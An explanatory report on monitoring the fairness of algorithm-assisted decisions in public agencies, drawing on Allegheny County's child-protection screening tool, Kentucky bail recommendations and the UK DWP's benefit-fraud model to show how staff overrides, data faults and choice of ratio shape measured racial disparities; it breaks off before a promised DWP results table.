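# Monitoring the Fairness of Algorithm-Assisted Decisions After Deployment: Referral Disparities and Long-Run Outcomes

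## What is being monitored when a model advises and a person decides?

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a predictive model advises a person who makes the decision. Public agencies use it where staff have many cases and little time, for example to decide which families to investigate, which benefit claims to check, or which jobseekers to offer extra help. The model converts the agency's existing records into a score or recommendation, which a staff member then follows or departs from, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Monitoring the fairness of these decisions after deployment means finding out whether they affect groups differently, how much of any difference is justified, and what happens to the people afterwards.

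Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million inhabitants and includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which advises the staff who answer reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the AFST as the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection. Two of the paper's three authors were on the team that built the tool, which matters when reading their results.

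US child-protection agencies call an incoming allegation a "referral", which can mislead readers. It is clearer to call the allegation a *report* and use *referral* for the staff decision to send a family on to a further step. In child protection, referring a family for investigation is called "screening in" the report, and declining to do so is called "screening out". The referral disparity is the difference between two groups' referral rates, or their ratio.

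### One report through the chain

When a teacher in Pittsburgh phones the hotline about a nine-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed, state staff first sort the report. An allegation of abuse, as Pennsylvania law defines it, becomes a Child Protective Services (CPS) report, which the county must investigate. Most other allegations, chiefly of neglect, become General Protective Services (GPS) reports, and county staff may choose whether to investigate those. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), a study the county commissioned, reports that GPS reports made up 79 percent of the total before the tool was introduced and 82 percent afterward.

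The hungry nine-year-old is a GPS case, so a call screener takes over. The screener notes the details, adds the rest of the household (say, a three-year-old brother) and looks up the county's existing records on them. The screener then runs the AFST, which estimates the probability that a judge will order each child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The inputs include earlier contact with child protection, court and jail records and the child's birth record, but not race. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest in the household. If the girl scores 12 and her brother 16, the screener sees 16.

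Near either end of the scale, staff may see a default decision instead of the score. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described in a summary of research on such models, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol" notice and preselects a screen-in. Screening out that report requires a supervisor's explicit override. A score of 1 to 12 with every child aged seven or over triggers a "low-risk protocol" notice and preselects a screen-out. Published accounts differ on whether a supervisor must also approve overriding the low-risk default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe a supervisor's override there too, while Rittenhouse and colleagues write that staff can screen in such a report without approval. The low-risk rule would not apply to this household at any score, because one child is three.

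Supervisors often override the tool's recommendation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), staff screened in only 61 percent of reports whose score made investigation "mandatory" from December 2016 to November 2018. One reason the department gave is that many of the highest-scoring children are older, with allegations that do not strike screeners as abuse or neglect. In the period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, which began in late October 2019, staff screened in 82 percent of reports under the high-risk default and 19 percent under the low-risk default.

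Some reports fall outside this discretion. The software scores CPS reports, but the score plays no part in the decision because the law determines it. Since July 2019, a new report about a family with an open case or investigation has gone to a full investigation unless it essentially repeats an allegation already on file. As of April 2017, about a tenth of incoming reports got no score because the county had only demographic details on the people involved.

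If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and has 60 days to finish the investigation. The investigator never sees the score. The investigator and supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can mean monitoring, services or, in severe cases, a petition that ends with a judge ordering the child into foster care. A stay in care ends with an exit, which can be a return home, adoption, guardianship or reaching adulthood. Some children come back into care after an exit, which is called a re-entry. The AFST predicts removal but not what happens afterward, such as whether the child goes home after three months or waits four years for an adoption.

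### Where a difference between groups can enter

Figures for 2015, the last full year before the tool, show how a gap builds up from step to step. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) published them in a data brief on racial disproportionality, calculating each step's rate among the children who reached the previous step.

| Step | Black children | White children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
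| Reported, per 1,000 children in the county | 168 | 48 | 3.5 |
| Investigated, per 1,000 reported | 713 | 615 | 1.2 |
| Accepted for service, per 1,000 investigated | 309 | 239 | 1.3 |
| Removed within a year, per 1,000 accepted | 219 | 238 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the rates together gives about 8.1 removals per 1,000 Black children in the county and 1.7 per 1,000 white children, nearly a fivefold difference. Most of that difference already exists when the county receives a referral. Anyone who looked only at the last row would conclude that white children were slightly more likely to be removed. Allegheny County now publishes *Racial Disproportionality in Child Welfare* (2022), a dashboard updated yearly, so that the public can see where in the system the disproportion arises.

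The 2017 brief does not explain the reporting gap. Teachers, doctors and neighbours may be quicker to report Black families, or Black children may face more of the hardship associated with maltreatment, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research supporting each explanation. The figures also depend on how groups are defined. The brief counts biracial children separately, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues classify a report as Black if any child on it is Black. By their definition, over half of reports involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black.

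The gap in reporting then carries over into the data. The AFST counts earlier reports against a family even if no investigator substantiated them, because they help to predict removal. So a community that attracts more calls this year tends to have higher scores next year. The first version of the tool also used records of publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, which would not have included a family that paid privately for the same treatment. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, by the tool's developers Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, acknowledges that reliance on government records could disadvantage people in poverty or from particular racial and ethnic groups, and adds that the human judgments such tools support are biased too. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children received a score in the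 high range (15 to 20), compared with 39 percent of white children.

The display rule can also contribute to disparities. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the household, which tends to be higher in larger households. Households with a child under seven also cannot qualify for the low-risk default. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports involving Black children tend to list more children, and more young ones.

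Screeners then use their own judgment. Before the tool existed, they referred reports involving Black children for investigation 6.4 percentage points more often than reports involving white children with similar allegations and the same score, which researchers calculated afterwards. Investigators, caseworkers and judges make later decisions.

### Scores, decisions and what happens to people

A monitor has to watch at least three things: the model's scores, the decisions staff make after seeing those scores, and what then happens to the people affected. A fair result on one does not guarantee a fair result on the others.

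The basic question about a score is what it measures and whether it means the same thing for each group. Allegheny County's current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model estimates the likelihood of court-ordered removal. Children can be harmed without being removed, and a removal reflects officials' judgment as well as conditions at home. The county argues that removal is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge orders it and the parents, child and county all have lawyers. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes the same problem in a Latin American country's national alert system. Officials presented the scores as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model estimated how close the child was to a particular administrative intervention.

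Staff decisions can diverge widely from scores. During the AFST's first year, a fault made the system display some wrong scores. The county's 2024 summary describes research showing that screeners' decisions in those cases tracked the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen. Presumably they were reading the same family histories themselves. Auditing only the displayed scores would have led to wrong conclusions about their decisions.

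Outcomes can diverge from both. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports in a different US county, where teams could consult a similar 1-to-20 score for some families and not for others. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the tool set no default. Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation or lead teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. Yet children in the group with access had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury. Teams had changed which families they investigated, apparently by weighing the current allegation against the family's history. Monitoring only the investigation rate would have missed the tool's effect.

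The decision to investigate can also change the likelihood of the event the model predicts, as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out. An investigation may bring help that makes removal unnecessary, or it may turn up facts that lead to removal. So when a high-scoring child stays at home, the model may have overestimated the risk, or the investigation may have prevented a removal.

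### Base rates and the two kinds of error

In a hypothetical example, staff receive 100 reports about children in group A, 10 of whom are in real danger, and 100 about children in group B, 20 of whom are. The base rate, or share of children in real danger, is therefore 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Staff are equally skilled with both groups, referring eight in ten of the children in danger and two in ten of the rest.

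In group A, staff make 26 referrals, of which 8 are correct and 18 are mistaken. The 18 are false positives, families who face an investigation they did not need. The 2 endangered children whom staff screened out are false negatives. In group B, staff make 32 referrals, of which 16 are correct and 16 are mistaken, and miss 4 children. The referral rates differ, 26 percent against 32, although staff applied the same standard to both groups. A larger share of group A's referrals are mistaken (18 of 26, against 16 of 32), while group B has twice as many missed children. One can count the same errors for the model by treating every score above some cut-off as a referral. The two counts differ wherever staff override the model.

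Nobody knows which children were truly in danger, so researchers use stand-ins. Rittenhouse and colleagues call a screened-out report a false negative if a child on it enters foster care within six months. Before the tool, false negatives made up 3.0 percent of GPS reports involving Black children and 1.5 percent of those involving white children. The researchers define false positives in two ways. If a false positive is a report after which no child entered care within six months, the rates were 42.8 percent for reports involving Black children and 37.0 percent for those involving white children. If it is a report in which the investigator substantiated nothing, the rates were 24.8 and 21.7 percent. Neither definition is quite right, because an investigation can help a family without ending in removal.

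Performance measures can also mislead when the outcome is very rare. The Latin American model drew on data for 3.9 million children, very few of whom the authorities had separated from their families. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, meaning that the model would rank a separated child above a non-separated one 94 times in 100. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* attributes part of this high figure to the ease of ranking the vast majority who were never at risk. At the cut-off the audit examined, the model detected 73 percent of separated children and scored the other 27 percent as not at risk.

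### Why the question stays open after launch

A result that is fair one year may not be fair the next, because much of what produces it keeps changing. The AFST has gone through several versions, and its inputs change even when the model does not. When the classification of behavioural-health diagnoses changed, some variables became much more or less common than they were in the data the developers used to derive the weights.

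Rules also change. In October 2019 the county widened the low-risk default, which until then had covered only scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12. A family could move from no default to a screen-out default without anything changing at home. Until March 2019, an investigation that reached its sixtieth day automatically became an open case. After that, it automatically did not, and the rate of case openings dropped noticeably. In a comparison of services before and after that date, the drop would look like a change in judgment or an effect of the tool. The pandemic changed the reports too. Schools and day-care centres were the largest source of reports in 2015, and call volumes dropped after March 2020, when in-person schooling stopped.

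Staff habits are harder to see. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score clashed with their own view, they explained it away by citing the model's reliance on old history and lack of context, and seldom changed the decision. Decisions about a group whose scores cluster in the middle would therefore be close to unaided human judgment, and any influence the tool has would be greater for groups with many extreme scores.

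Heavy workloads can lead staff to bypass the model. In late 2017, with colleagues leaving or on medical leave and call volumes rising, Allegheny's screeners began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the AFST. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile were found a week or two later to have high-risk scores. Frontline managers had not mentioned the practice, and the department had no monitoring that would have revealed it. The department said it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It has since tracked, week by week, how long each report waits for a score and for a decision.

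## Why does testing the model before launch not settle whether decisions are fair?

Before launch, developers can run a model on old records to check whether a score of 15 means the same risk for Black and white children, or how many children in each group would score above a cut-off. These tests cover only the scores, but staff make the decisions, and they depart from some recommendations more often than others. If they do so more for one group, or more in one direction, the disparity between groups can be smaller or larger in the decisions than in the scores, and researchers have recorded both results.

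### Call screeners who narrowed the gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions Allegheny's screeners made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those the AFST alone would have produced. Their "algorithm alone" policy screened in every report with a score of 15 or more and screened out the rest. They chose 15 because the software labelled scores from 15 to 20 "high risk", and because that cut-off would have produced an overall screen-in rate close to the real one. They left out reports on which staff had no discretion. They used scores that the county had recalculated, because the fault had put wrong scores on some screens.

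In April 2022 county staff told the researchers that the identifiers in their data sometimes failed to distinguish one child from another, and sent a cleaner dataset with a better way of excluding families who already had open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything on the new data in an *Extended Analysis* of the same paper. The number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

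| Percent of children screened in | Black, original data | White, original data | Gap | Black, corrected data | White, corrected data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (score of 15 or more) | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |

The main result holds in both versions, as the gap in staff decisions is less than half the gap the tool would have produced alone. In the original data, the staff gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20, although the tool's gap at 15 was its second largest.

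Correcting the data also changed other results. Staff had seemed to screen in about 10 percentage points more children after the tool arrived, but in the corrected data the rate did not change. The staff's own gap fell by 0.7 points after launch, rather than the 2.3 points found in the original data. The case for a cut-off of 15 also weakened, because in the corrected data it would have referred about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff referred about 47 percent. That difference in volume may explain part of the tool's wider gap, but probably not all of it, since a much stricter policy of screening in only the "mandatory" children, about a quarter of the total, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

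Correcting the data reversed the comparison of accuracy between the tool alone and staff. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was more accurate than staff in the original data, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent, but less accurate in the corrected data, by 48.4 to 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure was also weak because it scores a hypothetical decision by what happened after the real one, and an investigation can itself change whether a removal follows.

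The "tool alone" row shows roughly what a test before launch can measure, and anyone who had relied on it would have expected a gap more than twice as wide as the one families experienced. This makes the comparison useful even though the county designed the AFST to support human decisions, and its leaders say they never use it to automate one. It is a better defence than the one Cheng and colleagues give, which is that critics fear a county short of money might automate decisions one day. The comparison cannot show how the tool affected staff decisions, because that would take a good estimate of what the same staff would have decided without it.

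To find out why staff disagreed with the tool, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the thirteen thought the AFST scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and too low if they had little. In one case they observed, a judge had asked the agency to look into a family whose child was already in juvenile custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody. Five screeners said they took account of race because they thought people over-report Black families, while others said they ignored it. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer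 version of the tool, so they can only suggest likely reasons for those decisions.

### Overrides in two directions

The supervisor's remark fits the arithmetic. Staff can override in two directions, by rejecting a recommended referral or by referring someone whom the tool would have left alone. Dividing the shares that Cheng and colleagues published by the number of children on each side of the cut-off gives the override rates in the original data. (For white children whom the tool would have screened out and staff screened in, the paper's text gives a share of 29.5 percent, but its counts imply 19.5.)

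| Percent of children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would screen in, staff screened out | 31 | 35 |
| Tool would screen out, staff screened in | 45 | 40 |

When a child was Black, staff were less willing to drop an investigation the tool had recommended and more willing to add one it had not recommended. Even so, the gap narrowed by more than half.

Let *p* be the share of a group that the tool would refer, *a* the share of those referrals that staff reject, and *b* the share of the remaining people whom staff refer anyway. The group's referral rate is then *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, which simplifies to *b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). If staff override the tool at the same rates for both groups, the gap in decisions is the tool's gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). Across Black and white children together, Allegheny's staff rejected 33 percent of the tool's referrals and added 42 percent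 of the children it would have left out, which gives a multiplier of 0.25. Applying those rates equally to both groups would have cut the tool's 20-point gap to 5 points, but the actual gap was 9 points.

When staff often override the tool, their decisions show a smaller gap between groups than its recommendations do, even if nobody is aiming for fairness. Deciding each report by coin toss would close the gap completely, so a smaller gap is not in itself evidence of good judgement.

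The other 4 points are not necessarily bias either. Among children above the cut-off, 52 percent of Black children and 44 percent of white children had scores in the "mandatory" range, and Black children below the cut-off were more often in the middle band than in the low one. Based on the tool's scores, staff therefore had more reason to refer Black children. Using the cut-off also counts too many decisions as overrides, because the software made no recommendation for scores from 10 to 14.

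### When the displayed score was wrong

For part of the AFST's early use, database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so the software often displayed a score lower than the true one. This fault let researchers see how closely staff followed the displayed score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports from the period up to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. They screened in 66 percent of the reports that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Staff could see the correct records in a separate system, and they had learned to do the job without a score.

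The same researchers checked whether overrides differed between groups. After launch, the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among children whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. The researchers concluded that the tool had not significantly reduced or worsened the disparities.

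Averages over the whole office can hide differences between workers. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) sorted 76 screeners by experience: 11 seniors who had worked there before the AFST, 16 juniors who started after it, and 49 temporary staff. Their data covered 28,736 reports up to the end of 2019. For reports with a typical score and similar allegations and children, a junior was about 6 percentage points less likely than a senior to recommend screening in. Juniors also followed the score a little more closely, as each extra point raised the chance of a screen-in by 1.1 percentage points for a junior and 0.8 for a senior. This matters for monitoring because the seniors will leave, and years of deciding without a score may have helped them work around a wrong one. However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference by experience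 in how well staff coped with the fault.

They also showed how the fault could look like racial bias. At the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about Black children than one about white children. But the software was more likely to overstate the score for white children, and the difference fell to 0.2 points when the researchers accounted for the direction of the error. After the county repaired the fault, the gap at the same score was still 5.5 points, but it fell to 0.7 when they compared reports with similar allegations, ages and family sizes. They warn that old records can carry racial bias into the score, in which case these comparisons would understate the effect of race. Published accounts also differ on when the fault ended, as Cheng and colleagues treat displayed scores as correct after December 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova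 date the repair to February 2019.

These early results come from one county and mostly from one version of one tool, and they rest on administrative records. The records show that staff did not follow wrong scores, but not whether staff noticed the errors or had simply made up their minds from the file. The transcripts that Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed for their January 2026 study suggest the second explanation, at least for Douglas County. They cover 207 reports, some of which were randomly assigned to teams that could see the score. Those teams looked at it after their first discussion. The researchers found no significant association between score and decision, and identified only two decisions that a score changed, where the scores were 16 and 20.

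The two counties are hard to compare because only Allegheny's tool set defaults. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that for children whose correct scores were in the mandatory range, the screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent after launch. Staff may have responded to the score itself, or to the default and the extra step of overriding it.

### Judges who widened the gap

A change in Kentucky's bail rules makes it possible to study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a risk score. Judges there already had a risk score for each defendant. On the scale reproduced by the Minneapolis Fed, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require low- and moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these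 defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the recommendation did not change, before and after that date.

Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation did not cause all of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, which some may have been ignoring. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. From the jump there, she estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for this, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation alone, for cases near the boundary with high risk. Her explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame with the people who designed the rule if a released defendant commits a crime.

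The recommendation was the same for Black and white defendants at the same risk level, but the gap between them grew. Cheng and Chouldechova summarise two reasons from Albright (2019). Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient default more often than judges in counties with more Black residents. Judges also overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

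Much of the contrast between Kentucky and Pittsburgh comes from the recommendations that were being overridden. In Allegheny County, the tool would have referred far more Black children than white children, so overrides in both directions narrowed the gap. In Kentucky, everyone below the high-risk line received the same recommendation, so there was no gap to narrow and any unevenness in the overrides created one. New York City had a similar pattern. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that from 2021 to 2023 the city's assessment recommended releasing people without bail in 88 percent of cases, consistently across race and ethnicity. The assessment would have passed a test of its recommendations alone, even though judges did not depart from them consistently across those groups.

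Overrides can also cancel most of a tool's intended effect. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), the median judge in Kentucky granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The pretrial release rate for this group rose from 63 to 67 percent. That is a much smaller change than Albright found, but the measures differ because many defendants who face money bail pay it and go home.

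The same brief covers Virginia, where a risk assessment at sentencing identifies lower-risk offenders for alternatives to incarceration. Had judges followed the recommendations, the share of eligible offenders they diverted could have risen by up to a quarter, but it fell from 34 to 33 percent. The median judge diverted about 40 percent of the people the assessment recommended, and the American Constitution Society stresses that judges differed widely. Judges departed from the recommendations often enough that a racial gap could have opened or closed without any change in the tool, though these figures do not show that one widened in Virginia. Albright cites work by Skeem and colleagues, and by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges responded to algorithms differently depending on the defendant's age or socioeconomic status.

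### Why a fairer-looking model can leave a wider gap

Besides visibly overriding scores, staff combine them with what they already believe, which can reverse the usual advice about building a fair model. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows this formally for the common practice of leaving group membership out of the inputs.

A caseworker might think the average risk, on some scale, is 30 in group B and 10 in group A, when the true averages, which the model's training data reflect, are 22 and 18. The caseworker would be right that the groups differ but would think the gap is 20 when it is 4.

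A model that ignores group membership averages across the two groups and displays 20 for a family from either one. That matches the caseworker's average, so the caseworker has no reason to change either belief. If the model displayed 24, the caseworker would raise both figures by the same amount, provided they were equally unsure of each, and the gap between them would still be 20.

A model that uses group membership displays 22 for group B and 18 for group A. A caseworker who weighs these figures and their prior beliefs equally revises their estimates to 26 and 14, which cuts the gap to 12. In general, the new gap is (1 − *w*) times the believed gap plus *w* times the true gap, where *w* is the weight the caseworker gives the model's figure. That weight is larger when the model is based on more data and smaller when the caseworker is more confident in their prior beliefs.

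Used alone, the first model would produce no gap and the second a gap of 4, so the first would look fairer in a test before launch. But when this caseworker uses the models, the gap is 20 with the first and 12 with the second.

The result depends on the caseworker exaggerating a real difference between groups. A caseworker who underestimated the difference would show a wider gap after seeing group-specific figures. The analysis also assumes that people see one prediction at a time and update their beliefs sensibly. Gillis and colleagues add that there may be other reasons to keep protected characteristics out of a model, which their analysis does not capture.

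In an experiment testing this idea, participants estimated test-takers' maths scores from age, gender and education, with the help of the average score of similar people. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had in fact done better. When the average was specific to each gender, the difference disappeared. Participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths ability for each gender, but did not rate women lower than men with the same profile, so the cause differed somewhat from the one in the model.

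By this logic, leaving race out of the AFST's inputs does not by itself correct a screener who overestimates the danger in Black families. A score that differs from family to family might still correct that screener. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to such a score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children.

### What to count once the model is in use

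An agency needs two override rates for each group, one for recommended referrals that staff reject and one for reports that staff refer against the recommendation. If the two are combined, a group with 30 percent of its recommended referrals rejected can appear to have the same override rate as a group with 30 percent of its recommended non-referrals referred. Reports with no recommendation belong in neither rate.

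The denominator needs as much care. Published figures for how often Allegheny's staff accepted a mandatory screen-in include 61 percent from the county, 63 from Cheng and Chouldechova, 66 from De-Arteaga and colleagues and 79 from Cheng and colleagues. The figures cover different periods, some count reports and others children, and some use the score shown on screen and others the corrected score. An agency that changed its method from one year to the next could report a trend even if staff behavior had stayed the same.

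Override rates don't show what happens within each recommendation, so the agency also needs the gap at each score or narrow band of scores. The overall gap combines differences in how the groups' scores are spread with differences in how staff treat people who have the same score. In the corrected Allegheny data, 68 percent of Black children had high scores, 22 percent medium and 10 percent low, compared with 50, 26 and 24 percent of white children. Suppose staff had referred 60 percent of children with high scores, 30 percent with medium scores and 15 percent with low scores, regardless of race. The overall gap would have been about 7.5 points, close to the real one, even though staff treated both groups the same at every level. Retraining staff will not remove a gap of that kind. If there is a gap within bands, the agency needs to examine what staff know that the score leaves out, and whether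 the displayed scores were right.

The third breakdown is by worker. Part of the gap in Kentucky arose because judges in different counties followed the default to different degrees, and part arose because judges treated similar Black and white defendants differently. Comparing each judge's treatment of Black and white defendants would detect only the second part. Some workers' overrides may also be worth keeping. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges in their bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better on both accuracy and fairness. A policy based on an office-wide average would treat both groups the same.

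Comparisons between workers are only fair if the workers handle similar cases. Allegheny's supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced staff, though average scores were nearly equal across the experience groups. Samples are also small. In the 20 months for which both displayed and corrected scores exist, there were only 1,494 mandatory reports. Divided among dozens of screeners and at least two racial groups, these are too few to distinguish each screener's habits from chance, so an agency may have to pool several years of data or compare teams.

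None of this is possible unless the agency stores, for every report, the score that staff saw, the recommendation that came with it, who made the decision, and whether they opened the score before or after deciding. Recalculating the scores later does not replace that record. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to work out what the faulty software would have displayed for reports from before the launch, but they could not reproduce the fault.

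## Which numbers show a disparity in referrals?

The same records of scores and decisions can show a large gap between groups or none, depending on which figures an agency calculates from them. Suppose staff handle 1,000 reports about each of two groups, A and B. They refer 300 of group A's reports and 200 of group B's, and reviewers later judge 120 of group A's referrals and 100 of group B's to be correct. A group's referral rate, *r*, is its referrals divided by its reports, which is 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Its hit rate, *h*, is its correct referrals divided by its referrals, which is 40 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

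| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | *r*(A) − *r*(B) | 10 percentage points |
| Rate ratio | *r*(A) ÷ *r*(B) | 1.5 |
| Ratio within a score band | *r*(A) ÷ *r*(B), counting only cases in that band | needs the scores |
| Hit-rate ratio | *h*(A) ÷ *h*(B) | 0.8 |
| Stage ratio | share of A that passes a step ÷ share of B that passes it, among those who reached it | needs counts at each step |

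The difference in referral rates better shows how many people a gap affects, because it gives the extra referrals per 100 cases. The ratio compares the rates in relative terms. UK government statisticians call it a "relative likelihood", and auditors of hiring systems call it a "disparate impact ratio".

The ratio within a score band compares people with similar model scores. In the earlier illustration, where staff treated Black and white children alike at every score level, this ratio is 1 in every band, while the overall ratio is 1.18. But wide bands can mislead. Black children in Allegheny's "high" band more often had scores near the top of it, so a ratio above 1 there could come from differences in scores rather than from staff decisions. The ratio is also useful only where staff have discretion. If every case above a cut-off goes to a reviewer automatically, the ratio will be 1 on either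 side of the cut-off whatever the model does.

Stage ratios are convenient for a chain of decisions because they multiply to give the overall ratio, while rate differences do not combine this way. In Allegheny's 2015 figures, the four stage ratios multiply to the nearly fivefold gap in removals per child.

### What to divide by

Among children reported in 2015, Allegheny investigated Black children 1.2 times as often as white children. Among all children living in the county, it investigated about 120 of every 1,000 Black children and 30 of every 1,000 white children, a ratio of 4.1. Both ratios count the same investigations but divide them by different groups of children. The population rate measures how exposed a community is to investigation, including the effect of who gets reported, so it is the figure a parent needs when asking why so many families on the street have had a visit. A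 county that wants to judge its screeners needs the rate among reported children, which measures what the agency does with the calls it receives.

Even a referral rate per report is ambiguous, because it can include or exclude the reports that the law requires to be investigated. In a hypothetical county, one report in five goes to investigation automatically, and staff refer 50 percent of the remaining reports about group A and 38 percent of those about group B. Among the reports that staff decide on, the ratio of group A's rate to group B's is 1.32. Among all reports, the rates are 60 and 50.4 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.19. Automatic investigations pull the ratio towards 1, and the effect grows with their share of reports.

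Dividing by scored cases gives the fairest test of the model but leaves out every case it could not score, such as the tenth of Allegheny's reports that got no score in 2017. If the records hold less information about one group than another, that group will be under-represented in every figure based on the scores.

### Referred or not referred

Many agencies judge the size of a ratio by the "four-fifths" rule, which comes from US guidelines on employee selection published in 1978. Under that rule, it is a sign of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the UK version, a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 indicates a disparity. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80, so swapping the two groups does not change the result.

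Whether the ratio falls inside the band can depend on whether we compare the shares of people referred or the shares not referred. If the referral rates are 30 and 20 percent, their ratio is 1.5, well outside the band. The shares not referred are then 70 and 80 percent, and their ratio is 0.875, inside the band.

| Referral rates, A and B | Difference in points | Ratio of referral | Ratio of non-referral |
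|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.875 |
| 3% and 2% | 1 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 | 1.125 | 0.50 |

The rule comes from hiring, where it counts an outcome people want, but in fraud checks or child-protection investigations it counts one that most people want to avoid. When referrals are rare, the ratio between groups' referral rates can be very large while the ratio between their non-referral rates stays close to 1. An agency that chose which ratio to use after seeing the data could therefore nearly always meet the rule.

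The difference between the groups' rates is the same size whether we count referrals or non-referrals. The odds ratio simply becomes its reciprocal: the odds of referral here are 30 to 70 against 20 to 80, a ratio of 1.71, and the ratio for non-referral is 1 ÷ 1.71. But few readers find odds intuitive, so it is simpler to publish both groups' raw rates, from which anyone can calculate the other measures. Sometimes the framing doesn't change whether decisions pass or fail. In the corrected Allegheny data, staff decisions pass under both framings (1.16 and 0.875), and the tool alone, with its cut-off of 15, fails under both (1.36 and 0.64).

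### The DWP's two ratios

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance during the weeks they wait for their first payment. A machine learning model scores these requests for fraud risk, and an employee approves or declines the ones it marks as high risk. The employee sees no score and does not know whether the model sent the case. According to the National Audit Office report *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the model has been in use since May 2022, and the DWP first published detailed fairness results in July 2025.

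Those results, in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and use two measures. "Risking disparity" is the share of a group's scored requests that the model marked high risk, divided by the same share for a comparator group. "Outcome disparity" is the group's hit rate, meaning the share of its high-risk requests that an employee then refused, divided by the comparator's hit rate. Because every refusal counts as a correct prediction, wrongly refusing an honest claimant raises the hit rate.

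The DWP used the largest group as the comparator in each case: claimants aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants and people who reported no illness. The last column below is the product of the two ratios. It gives the chance, relative to the comparator, that the model would refer a group's scored request and the request would then be refused.

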